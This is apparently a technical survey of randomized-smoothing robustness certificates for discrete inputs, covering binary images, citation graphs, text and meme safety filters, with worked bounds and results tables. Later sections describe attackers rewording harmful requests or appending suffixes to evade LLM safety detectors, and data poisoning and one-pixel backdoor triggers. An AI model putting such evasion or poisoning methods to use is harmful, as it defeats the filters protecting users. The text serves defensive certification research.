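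The remaining step is to count the outcomes in each region. At the r positions that the attacker changed, an outcome can have the original value, the attacker's value or some third value. At the other d − r positions, it either keeps the shared value or differs from both inputs. Standard formulas for combinations give the number of outcomes for each pair of u and v. Multiplying this number by the probability of one outcome gives the region's probability.

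There can be up to (d + 1)² regions. The calculation took less than a second for binary images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and about four days for each noise level and each r for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values. The counts are very large, and the probabilities are far too small for standard floating-point arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used exact integers of arbitrary length because they could not control the error of a calculation with logarithms. Where they had to round, they rounded the required vote up, so the certificate stays valid.

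### Handwritten digits and molecules

Their main comparison with Gaussian noise uses the MNIST handwritten digits, with every pixel set to black or white. They trained a small network on images whose pixels were each flipped with probability 0.2 and certified it both ways. They trained another network on unrounded images with Gaussian noise of the matching σ, 0.59. The rule above gives the votes needed for the calculation by region.

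| Changed pixels | Vote needed, by region | Flip-trained network, by region | Flip-trained network, Gaussian formula | Gaussian-trained network, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 92.1% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.969 | 77.4% | 55.7% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 53.9% | 27.2% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 0.993 | 52.4% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 0.997 | 35.7% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 0.9990 | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
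| 7 | 0.9997 | 9.7% | 0% | 0% |

The average certified radius was 3.46 pixels when computed region by region. The Gaussian formula gave 1.80 for the same network and 2.38 for the network trained on Gaussian noise. If anything, the set-up favoured the Gaussian formula, because Lee and colleagues chose the noise level that gave it the largest average radius on their validation images.

In the table, certified accuracy hardly falls between three and four pixels because the thresholds are almost the same, 0.9922 and 0.9927. The Gaussian columns drop to zero at six pixels because 100,000 samples can't certify an ℓ2 radius above 3.81 × 0.594 = 2.26, whose square, 5.1, is less than six.

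An exhaustive search over all changes of one or two pixels found that the network's true accuracy under attack was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, while its certified accuracy was only 92.1% and 77.4%. No certificate based only on the votes can be tighter, so closing this gap requires more information about the classifier.

Lee and colleagues did this for decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each feature appears in at most one question in their trees, so changes in one branch don't affect the other. At every question, a program tries each way of dividing the r changes between the question's feature and the two branches below it, and keeps the worst result. This gives the exact worst case. They tested the method on 1,513 molecules, each described by 1,024 features that record which chemical substructures it contains. The general bound understated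 the worst-case probability of the correct class by 0.36 on average for one change and by 0.40 for two. One well-chosen change could always completely reverse the prediction of an ordinary tree without smoothing.

### From four days to milliseconds

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) removed almost all of the computation. Wherever x and the altered input agree, the noise has the same distribution for both, so those positions cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The probabilities of their possible outcomes sum to 1, which leaves only the r changed positions to compute, however long the input is. Under Gaussian noise, the directions perpendicular to the change dropped out in the same way.

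For binary data this leaves r + 1 regions, one for each number of flips among the changed bits, as in the worked example. With more than two possible values, the regions depend on the number of changed positions that show the original value minus the number that show the attacker's value. This difference runs from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions. The saving is largest for graphs. A graph with n nodes has n² possible entries in its table of edges, and the older method could need around n⁴ regions. For a graph of 2,810 nodes, that is about 60 trillion regions, while a certificate covering ten changes needs only 11 with the newer method.

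The regions also come in order of their ratio, so they don't need sorting. On ImageNet, computing the certificate took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, not counting the time to run the network on noisy images. The radii are identical because both methods find the same minimum. An earlier certificate based on divergences took 28 milliseconds, but it was not tight. It certified 36% of images against one change, compared with 54% for the exact methods.

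In effect, Bojchevski and colleagues replace the normal distribution in the Gaussian proof with a distribution over numbers of flips. The lowest vote under Gaussian noise was Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). For binary data it becomes

F′(F⁻¹(p_A)),

where F(q) is the probability of at most q flips among the changed bits, starting from x, and F′(q) is the probability of landing in the same regions from the altered input. (Between whole numbers, one interpolates to account for the fraction of the last region.) With Gaussian noise, the two curves are the same curve shifted by ‖δ‖, so we can solve for ‖δ‖. Here both curves change shape with every additional r, and no standard function isolates r. The program simply tries r = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the vote drops to one half. The answer is exact, but it isn't in closed form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* draws the same line, with a formula for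 Gaussian noise and a computed recipe for other schemes.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same calculation and states that, in general, it requires a small number of regions whose probabilities are easy to compute. Grouping whole training sets in the same way can violate both requirements.

### Photographs under replacement noise

On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues compared replacement noise with the Gaussian models released by Cohen and colleagues. The radius counts individual colour values, three per pixel. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so changing r of them again gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most √r. The table shows the best noise level for each method.

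| Changed values | Replacement noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The best results came from very heavy noise. Keeping 40% of the values gave the 53.8% for one change, whereas keeping 50% gave only 41.2%. The lighter noise did leave the network slightly more accurate on unattacked images, but it also raises the threshold that p_A must exceed. Suppose the attacker changes one value, which has 256 possible levels, and the noise keeps 40% of values. The region where the noise keeps the original level has probability 0.4 from x and 0.002 from the altered input. The 254 levels that match neither input together have probability 0.598 from both. The threshold lies inside this middle region, at a p_A of 0.898. If the noise keeps 50% of values, the first two regions together contribute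 exactly one half at the altered input, so f must also return the predicted class in part of the last region, where the noise produces the attacker's level. This raises the threshold to 0.998.

Each noise level also has a maximum radius. With 40% of the values kept, smoothing certified 33.8% of images against three changes and none against four. Certifying four changes would require a vote share of about 0.99999, which 100,000 samples are too few to establish.

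### Different noise for adding and deleting edges

Using one flip probability for zeros and ones works badly on graphs because almost all possible edges are absent. Bojchevski and colleagues illustrate this with Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers with an average of about six citation links each. Flipping every entry in the table of edges with a probability of only 1% adds about 28 random links to each paper, so they far outnumber the real ones. But such a small probability gives very little robustness.

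To fix this, they use two probabilities, a low one for adding an edge that isn't there and a high one for deleting an edge that is. A certificate then has two radii, one for edges an attacker adds and one for edges the attacker deletes. For r_a additions and r_d deletions there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions. The regions' probabilities follow a Poisson-binomial distribution (the number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances of success), which a short recursive formula computes.

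Suppose the noise adds an edge with probability 0.01 and deletes one with probability 0.6. Filling the budget as before gives these thresholds for p_A:

| Attacker's changes | Vote needed for deletions | Vote needed for additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.986 |

Deletions are much easier to certify because the noise already removes most of the edges. If a classifier keeps its answer under that much random deletion, the answer is unlikely to change when a few more edges are deleted. Additions are harder because the noisy copies rarely contain any particular false edge, so the vote provides little information about how f would respond to it.

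### Results on citation networks

Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on graph neural networks, which classify each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. No earlier certificate had applied to every such network. In the Cora-ML dataset, each node is a paper, and its features record which of 2,879 words appear in the abstract. An average abstract contains about 51 of them, so flipping each feature with probability 0.1 adds around 280 false words. This was the highest single probability that left the classifier reasonably accurate. The table gives the average certified radius for changes to the words, using a standard network, GCN.

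| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

An earlier method that hides all but a fifth of the entries certified a radius of 2.01 for either kind of change. Splitting the probabilities raised both radii with little loss of accuracy. For changes to the words, accuracy on unattacked data varied by at most two percentage points across the noise settings compared. Raising the deletion probability from 0.6 to 0.8 also helped against additions, because the noise then deletes most of the words the attacker adds.

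The last row is a special case that does have a formula. If the noise never adds words and the attacker only deletes them, the altered input always produces noisy copies without the deleted words. The original produces such copies with probability s^r, where s is the chance of deleting a word. The winning class can lose all its other copies, and its vote can fall to 1 − (1 − p_A)/s^r. This stays above one half as long as

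r < log(2(1 − p_A)) / log(s).

At p_A = 0.99 and s = 0.8, this certifies 17 deletions. For additions under the same noise, the lowest vote is p_A·s^r. Since 0.8⁴ is 0.41, which is below 0.5, no vote can certify more than three additions, which is why the last row has such a low value in that column. If the noise also adds words, even with a probability of 0.01, this limit disappears, because the noisy copies of x then sometimes contain the attacker's words.

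Noise that only deletes edges is still useful when an attacker has added edges before the defender sees the graph. The clean graph is then the observed graph with some edges deleted. If the clean graph lies within the deletion radius, the smoothed classifier predicts the same class for both graphs.

These experiments also use the runner-up's vote, like the full form of the Gaussian formula. The procedure assigns the winner's vote to regions starting from the lowest ratio, and the runner-up's starting from the highest, then compares the two totals at the altered input. However, the bounds on all the classes' votes must hold at once, so each bound has to be looser. In a test on Cora-ML, this version certified about 1.2 percentage points more nodes on average, but the simpler version did better at large radii.

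Edges were harder to protect than words, and added edges were the hardest. Most papers have so few links that a handful of false ones to papers of another class can outweigh them. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed words, while APPNP, which spreads predictions along the links, was the most robust to changed edges. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the models is really robust, especially to changed edges.

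Certifying each node with a million noisy samples took about half a second, most of it spent running the network. The method treats each node separately, but the study suggests that a certificate could use the fact that linked papers often belong to the same class.

According to *AuditVotes* (2025), random noise was still the main way to certify graph classifiers. The alternative is to divide the edges into fixed groups, classify each of the resulting subgraphs and take a vote. A changed edge then affects only the subgraphs that contain it, and there is no sampling error. Using more groups lets the vote withstand more changed edges but gives each subgraph fewer edges to classify from, so this approach also trades accuracy for robustness.

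## Text, and text combined with images

Most of the discrete examples so far had two possible values per entry, but a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, which greatly reduces what replacement noise can certify. Masking noise, which hides tokens instead of swapping them, is easier to analyse, and its certified radius has a formula.

### Masking noise

Masking noise hides each token independently with probability β, putting a marker in its place. If an attacker changes d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^d. The original and altered texts then produce the same noisy copies with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Every other noisy copy of the original shows at least one of the d original tokens. The altered text can never produce such a copy, so the ratio is 0.

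The worst classifier puts as much of its vote as possible on the copies with ratio 0, which have a total probability of 1 − β^d and contribute no votes at the altered input. The rest of its vote comes from copies with ratio 1 and survives in full. The lowest possible vote is therefore

p_A − (1 − β^d).

The certificate holds while this is at least τ, the threshold that the vote has to reach (one half for a majority vote). Solving for d gives the radius that Chen and colleagues derive, the largest whole number d with

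d ≤ ln(1 − p_A + τ) / ln β.

With β = 0.9, p_A = 0.99 and τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is ln(0.51)/ln(0.9) = 6.39, so the radius is six tokens. Six changes can lower the vote to 0.52, and seven could lower it to 0.47. At this noise level, the votes needed for each radius are:

| Changed tokens | Vote needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.771 |
| 4 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.969 |
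| 7 | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can't certify seven changes, because the noise hides all seven tokens in only 48% of the copies, and the classifier might output a different label on all the others. For the same reason, a majority vote can't certify a single change unless β is above one half, which means the classifier has to work with more than half of the text missing.

### Repeated ratios and closed forms

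Masking noise has a formula for its certified radius, even though its likelihood ratio takes only two values on noisy copies of the original. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Delattre and colleagues that discrete noise precludes closed-form certificates because many noisy samples share the same likelihood ratio. They acknowledge in an appendix that masking noise leads to closed-form expressions.

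Repeated ratios do mean that the calculation has to split a region, but that takes only simple arithmetic.

The main obstacle is the number of distinct ratios. The lowest possible vote is a piecewise linear function of p_A, with one segment for each ratio. Masking noise has a flat segment followed by one with slope 1, and every useful certificate lies on the second, so d can be found by solving a single equation. Replacement noise has up to 2d + 1 segments. Their lengths all change with d, and so does the segment that contains p_A.

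Gaussian noise has infinitely many distinct ratios and still gives a formula, but only thanks to its shifted normal curve, which replacement noise lacks.

### Replacement noise over a vocabulary

If β is now the probability of replacing a token and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, the noise turns a token into any particular other one with probability α = β/(|V| − 1). As with bits and graph edges, only the d changed positions matter. Suppose a noisy copy shows the original token at a of these positions, the attacker's token at b of them, and some third token at the rest. The number of such outcomes is

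d! / (a! b! (d − a − b)!) · (|V| − 2)^(d−a−b).

Each outcome has probability (1 − β)^a · α^(d−a) from the original text and (1 − β)^b · α^(d−b) from the altered text, so the likelihood ratio is ((1 − β)/α)^(b−a). For three changed tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the size Chen and colleagues use, about 127 trillion outcomes fall into ten groups with only seven different ratios. A program then fills the vote greedily, starting with the lowest ratio.

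With one changed token and β = 0.25, there are three groups:

| Token shown at the changed position | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.000005 | 0.000007 |
| Any third token | 0.249995 | 0.249995 | 1 |
| Attacker's | 0.000005 | 0.75 | 150,768 |

Masking noise with the same β would give 0.75 and 0 in the first row, 0.25 and 0.25 in the second, and no third row for copies of the original. The two certificates are almost the same because a random draw from 50,257 tokens is almost never the attacker's choice. Chen and colleagues prove that the certificates become identical as the vocabulary grows, for any p_A below 1.

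They also prove that replacement noise never gives a smaller radius than masking noise with the same p_A, β and τ, provided the noise is at least as likely to keep a token as to replace it with any particular alternative. The argument resembles the one about rounding Gaussian noise to bits. A program can turn masked text into text with exactly the distribution of replacement noise by filling every gap with a random token and randomizing a few of the visible tokens. The program and the classifier together form a base classifier for masked text, so the masking certificate covers them. Similar processing turns noise over a large vocabulary into noise over a small one, so a larger vocabulary never gives a larger certificate under the same kind of condition.

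For a majority vote and β = 0.25, the vote needed to certify a single changed token rises as follows:

| Vocabulary size | Vote needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.981 |
| 256 | 0.9993 |
| 50,257 | 0.999997 |
| Masking noise | impossible |

With a full vocabulary, the defender would need about two million unanimous samples at a failure probability of 0.001. Replacement noise does have the theoretical advantage of allowing an infinite radius. It can turn any text into any other, so a classifier with a vote of exactly 1 gives the same answer on every text, but no finite sample can establish such a vote.

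### Certificates for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues used both kinds of noise on safety detectors, which are language models instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe. An attacker tries to reword a harmful request so that the detector labels it safe. The smoothed detector's score is the share of noisy copies that the base detector labels unsafe, and the certificate guarantees that this score stays above τ.

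Many requests express their harmful intent in two or three words, so heavy noise would often erase it. The main tests therefore use β = 0.1, which is far too little noise for a majority vote. Chen and colleagues compensate with a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed detector flags a request if more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks unsafe.

They chose the threshold using 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate for that prompt is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, the test doesn't independently estimate how often the smoothed detector would flag harmless requests in use.

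The table gives the average certified radius on 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each. A separate model cleaned up the corrupted text in each copy before it went to the detector. The detectors are models from 2023 and 2024.

| Detector | Masking noise | Replacement noise |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

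Replacement noise doesn't perform better than masking overall, despite the theorem, because the theorem compares them at equal p_A. Masking marks the positions the model needs to restore. Replacement leaves them unmarked, and the model sometimes changes a harmful word into a harmless one, which lowers the vote.

These radii depend almost entirely on the threshold. The averages below combine the results for Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o.

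| Threshold τ | Masking noise | Replacement noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A better detector would get the same zeros. With β = 0.1, the noise hides a changed token in only a tenth of the copies, so the highest score masking noise can guarantee after one change is 0.1, and only if the vote was exactly unanimous. Replacement noise could in principle guarantee slightly more, but a million unanimous samples are slightly too few to show it. Even at the lowest threshold, the masking formula can't certify more than four changed tokens at this noise level.

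A low threshold also means the detector has to check many noisy copies. If an attacker pushed the score down to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a filter that checked 1,000 copies would find no unsafe copy 95% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 100,000 copies. The certificate applies to the exact score, so it doesn't protect a deployment that checks fewer copies.

### Edit counts and meaning

A larger radius isn't always desirable for text. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed before a request stops expressing a harmful intent. If the intent depends on a harmful action and a target, K may be 2. An ideal detector should then change its answer after two well-chosen edits, so its radius can be at most K − 1, or one token.

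They estimated K for all 50 requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's certified radius of 2.02 is close to this limit. No second group of annotators checked the estimates.

A certified radius can exceed the limit. When GPT-4o restored the masked text for the Llama-3 detector, the average radius rose to 2.76, probably because GPT-4o could guess a harmful request from its context. The certificates are valid, but if a request's radius reaches K, its certificate guarantees that the detector will flag at least one text that no longer has the harmful meaning.

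K also limits the vote, because the noise hits all K critical tokens at once with probability β^K. If the detector can't recognize the harmful intent in copies where this happens, p_A is at most 1 − β^K. The earlier example, with β = 0.9 and a vote of 0.99, would therefore require a K of at least 44. A one-sentence request can't have that many critical tokens, though a long review that repeats its opinion in many ways might.

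Chen and colleagues repeated each request several times to show the effect of redundancy. The table lists average radii for the Llama-3 detector under masking noise.

| Copies of the request | Radius, β = 0.1 | Radius, β = 0.25 | Average K − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.60 |

They attribute the widening gap to noise that removes important information, but a longer request is less likely to lose all of it, since β^K shrinks as K grows. A simpler explanation may be the limit set by the masking formula. At this threshold, the formula allows at most four changes for β = 0.1 and seven for β = 0.25, and the averages level off just below those values.

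The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Inserting one word at the start shifts every later token by one position, and certificates for substitutions don't cover insertions or deletions.

Text appended at the end is easier to handle, because the defender can pad the prompt in advance and treat the attacker's suffix as changed padding. Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged and applied masking noise to the rest of the request and the padding. For the Llama-3 detector, the average radius was 6.57 changed tokens at β = 0.25 and 12.35 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the detector receives only the ten protected tokens, so no suffix can affect it and the radius is infinite. This includes suffixes that make the request harmless, such as an instruction not to answer it.

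A certificate can instead assume that the attacker only substitutes synonyms. Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier certificate of this kind, the noise also substitutes synonyms and has the same structure as masking noise. Each noisy sentence either can come from only one version of the text or is equally likely to come from both.

### One certificate for text and image

A hateful meme may pair a photograph and a caption that are each harmless alone. An attacker can alter both, so the noise has to cover both. Delattre and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and, independently, discrete noise to the text. They ask how far the vote can fall if the attacker changes up to d tokens and moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to r.

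Certifying the text and image separately and then combining the two radii doesn't give a valid certificate against changes to both. Each certificate holds only if the other part is unchanged. Each also allows an attack on its own part to use up the whole margin between the vote and the threshold, so attacks on both parts together could exceed it.

Masking noise makes this easy to see, because the combined problem also has a formula. The worst classifier again starts with the copies in which at least one changed token is visible. In the remaining share β^d of the copies, only the image differs, and there the worst classifier is a half-space, as in the Gaussian proof. The lowest vote is therefore

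β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/β^d) − r/σ),

and setting this equal to τ gives an image radius of

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/β^d) − Φ⁻¹(τ/β^d)).

For d = 0 and τ = ½ this is the ordinary Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With β = 0.9, p_A = 0.99, τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, it gives:

| Changed tokens | Image radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.26 |
| 7 | none |

Separate certificates would cover either up to six changed tokens or an image perturbation within a radius of 1.16. An attacker who used both in full could change the answer, because the certified image radius falls to 0.26 once six tokens have changed.

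For other text noise, the worst classifier depends on the text and image together. The combined likelihood ratio is the product of the text ratio and the image ratio, so a noisy copy with a low text ratio and a high image ratio may rank the same as one with a high text ratio and a low image ratio. Delattre and colleagues prove that, in general, separate thresholds on the two ratios can't describe the worst classifier.

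The Gaussian part does make one step easier. With text alone, the probability that the ratio is at most t rises in steps as t increases, and p_A usually falls in the middle of a step. The image noise adds a normally distributed amount to the logarithm of the ratio, which smooths the steps into a continuous, rising curve:

F(t) = Σ P(z) · Φ(r/2σ + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z))).

The sum runs over the possible noisy texts z, where P(z) is the probability that the noise turns the original text into z, and γ(z) is the text ratio of z. Exactly one t satisfies F(t) = p_A, so no region needs splitting. The lowest vote at the altered input is a similar sum, weighted by the altered text's probabilities instead, with r/σ subtracted inside each Φ.

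There is still no general formula for t or for the radius, because both equations contain weighted sums of Φ terms, like those in the invented example at the start of this reference. A program has to search for t inside an outer search for the largest r at which the vote stays above τ. It also has to take a minimum over all permitted changes to the text. If the noise lacks the symmetry of masking or replacement noise, the program has to enumerate the altered texts or otherwise bound this minimum.

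Suppose the discrete part is a single bit that the noise flips with probability 0.1, and p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 as before. If the attacker flips that bit, each equation has two Φ terms, and the search gives an image radius of about 0.71.

### Tests on census records and memes

Delattre and colleagues first tried the method on census records that combine numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. A linear classifier predicted each person's income bracket. When the attacker couldn't change any categories, certified accuracy was still above 30% at a radius of 1.9 in the standardized numbers, but when the attacker could change two, it fell to zero at a radius of 0.75.

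Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks images and text against a safety policy. From a collection of hateful memes, they selected 400 that the model flagged only when it was given the image and text together. They applied replacement noise with β = 0.25 to the text, generated 10,000 noisy copies of each meme, and used Chen and colleagues' threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The averages below cover 100 memes for which at least one method certified some robustness, so these averages overstate the result for the whole set.

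| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Combined | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The last row combines more than one guarantee. The image radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token, and it shrinks as the attacker appends more. For changes anywhere in the text, the average number of certified tokens fell from 1.02 with text alone to 0.33 with the combined certificate.

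The low threshold accounts for much of the gap between the image radii and the smaller radii in the ImageNet tests. With a threshold τ, the Gaussian radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At σ = 1, even a vote split equally (p_A = 1/2) would give a radius of 3.91.

On 20 memes, an attack designed for the smoothed filter used the full certified budgets for both text and image and raised the average share of noisy copies labelled "safe" to 74%. That would typically have been enough to pass a majority vote, but the share had to exceed 99.995% to break the certificate.

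Certified accuracy on the memes was 38% for three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, using σ = 0.5. With five or more tokens, it was close to zero even for tiny image changes. In a broader safety benchmark of 1,680 items, 7.5% were unsafe solely because of the combination of text and image. The method transferred to this small part of the benchmark, with average certified values of 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

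The text noise caused most of the loss in accuracy. Replacing a quarter of all tokens reduced the share of memes that the filter flagged from 100% to 32%, while noise on the suffix alone reduced it only to 95%. A full set of combined radii took about 500 seconds per meme on one H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Most of that time was spent running the model, and the numerical searches took less than one second.

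Delattre and colleagues also compared their method with MMCert, which shows the model random parts of the text and the image. They report that MMCert certified none of 100 memes. With half of the text and half of the image visible, the average vote for "unsafe" was 0.12, far above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so they must have used a higher threshold for MMCert than for their own method. Their conclusion probably holds anyway, because when half of the elements are visible, one change can affect half of the copies, and a vote of 0.12 is too low to certify at any threshold.

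### Recent certificates for language models

Several recent defences for language models also come with stated guarantees, but these differ in their assumptions and in whether their proofs support them.

SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the probability that this stops an adversarial suffix, which is the binomial probability that at least half of the copies avoid a harmful response. The formula assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning roughly that it stops working once enough of its characters change. A defender can't establish this for every suffix by counting votes, so the result isn't a certificate for an arbitrary model. Chen and colleagues drop the assumption and treat the character changes as replacement noise. This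 gave the GPT-4o detector an average radius of 3.84 characters, again at the threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep a random set of exactly k of the user's N tokens and hide the rest. They leave the system prompt untouched, since the attacker can't alter it. They also fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text. If the attacker changes r tokens, the probability that none of them is visible is

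ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This plays the role of β^d in the masking formula.

Their theorem certifies the answer if p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, but this threshold is too low by 1. Their proof shows that the winner's probability can fall by 1 − ρ and the runner-up's can rise by 1 − ρ, so the condition should be p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

Suppose the noise keeps seven of a prompt's ten tokens and the attacker changes one, so ρ is 0.3. A model that refuses on 80% of the noisy copies has a margin of 0.6, which exceeds 1 − 2ρ = 0.4, so the theorem certifies the refusal. But the changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. If the model complies on all of those, the refusal vote drops to 10% and the answer changes.

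Keeping 70% of the tokens can't certify even one change under the condition that the proof supports. Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens for this setting against one of the attacks they tested. Their own incorrect condition can't explain that figure either, because it allows at most seven changes with 100,000 samples. When the noise keeps a tenth of the tokens, the correct limit is six changes, the same as for masking noise with β = 0.9, but they report a median of 28. The error doesn't affect their measurements of actual attacks, in which the defence reduced one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. Those measurements are evidence that the defence works empirically, but they don't support the claimed certificate.

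Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to get larger radii by keeping the noisy text readable. They hide random words, fill the gaps with similar words, group the results by meaning and count votes only in the largest group. Their bound on how far a vote can change is the usual 1 − ρ multiplied by a "stability" factor γ between 0 and 1.

A γ below 1 enlarges the radius, but it requires evidence that the classifier is less sensitive than the worst case. The certification algorithm takes γ as an input and doesn't derive it from the votes. Even γ = 1 needs care when the noise replaces words with synonyms. The usual proof assumes that the original and altered texts become identical once the noise has replaced every changed word, but they can still differ because a synonym depends on the word it replaces.

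Counting only the largest group has the problem that Khilji and colleagues found with filtered votes, because changing the input can also change which copies pass the filter. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping helps if it raises the winner's share and lowers every rival's, but they assume this only for the original text, not for the altered one. They also count changes in a shortened input, after a language model has picked out the most important words. Changing one word of the full text could alter that selection and so change several words of the shortened input.

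*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* addresses the weakness of edit counts more directly. It selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The certificate holds within limits on both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move, so replacing a word with a near neighbour counts for less than replacing it with a distant one. However, words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. Padding turns an appended suffix into a set of replacements, so the guarantee covers suffixes only within a fixed total length.

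## Smoothing over training sets: the cases with a formula

The attacks so far changed the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead changes the training examples so that the model learns something wrong. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on a spam filter. The attacker fills spam messages with words from ordinary emails. After training on these messages, the filter treats the words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

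A backdoor attack changes both the training data and a later input. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and labels them with a class they choose. The model learns to connect the trigger with that class, so it returns that class when the attacker adds the trigger to a new image. It still works normally on ordinary images, which makes the tampering hard to notice. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *RAB* that a trigger can be as small as one pixel.

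Developers often collect training data from websites and users they can't check, and an attacker may need to alter very little of it. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack that altered 1% of a dataset and made the model misclassify a chosen image 90% of the time.

### Training as part of the base classifier

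The smoothing theorems assume nothing about the base classifier f, so f can include the training. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defines f as a function that takes a training set and one test input, trains a model, and returns the model's answer for that input. To smooth this function, one randomizes the training set many times, trains a model on each version and takes a majority vote.

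The top-class probability p_A is now the probability that a model trained on a randomized training set returns the winning class. The certified radius measures changes to the training set, for example the number of altered examples. Each sample of the noise requires a full training run, so 100,000 samples are usually infeasible, and the experiments below typically use about 1,000 models. The same models can be reused for every test input, but each input has its own vote and radius.

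The defender usually has only the training set that the attacker may have altered, and counts the votes on that set. This is enough when the distance is symmetric. If the clean training set lies within the certified radius of the altered one, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for both.

A certified answer may still be wrong, but only if it would have been wrong without the attack, as Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. He prefers this kind of guarantee for sensitive decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole. Earlier certified defences bounded the average accuracy over many inputs, which leaves an attacker free to target one person.

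### Gaussian noise on every training example

Weber and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every value in every training example. A training set of n images with d values each is a list of nd numbers, so this is ordinary Gaussian noise in a larger space. The Gaussian proof applies unchanged. If the attacker adds a vector δᵢ to example i, the answer stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

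The certificate is tight for the same reason as before. But the distance now adds up over the whole training set. If the attacker moves m examples by a distance of ε each, the total distance is ε√m, so the radius for each example shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With p_A = 0.9 and the short form of the formula, this gives:

| Altered examples | Certified change to each, σ = 0.5 | σ needed to certify a change of 1 to each |
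|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 7.8 |
| 600 | 0.026 | 19 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a σ of 7.8 would leave little of the image to learn from. Rose and Oprea make the same point about this method, called RAB. To match methods that subsample the training data, its σ would have to grow in proportion to ε√m, which would destroy its accuracy.

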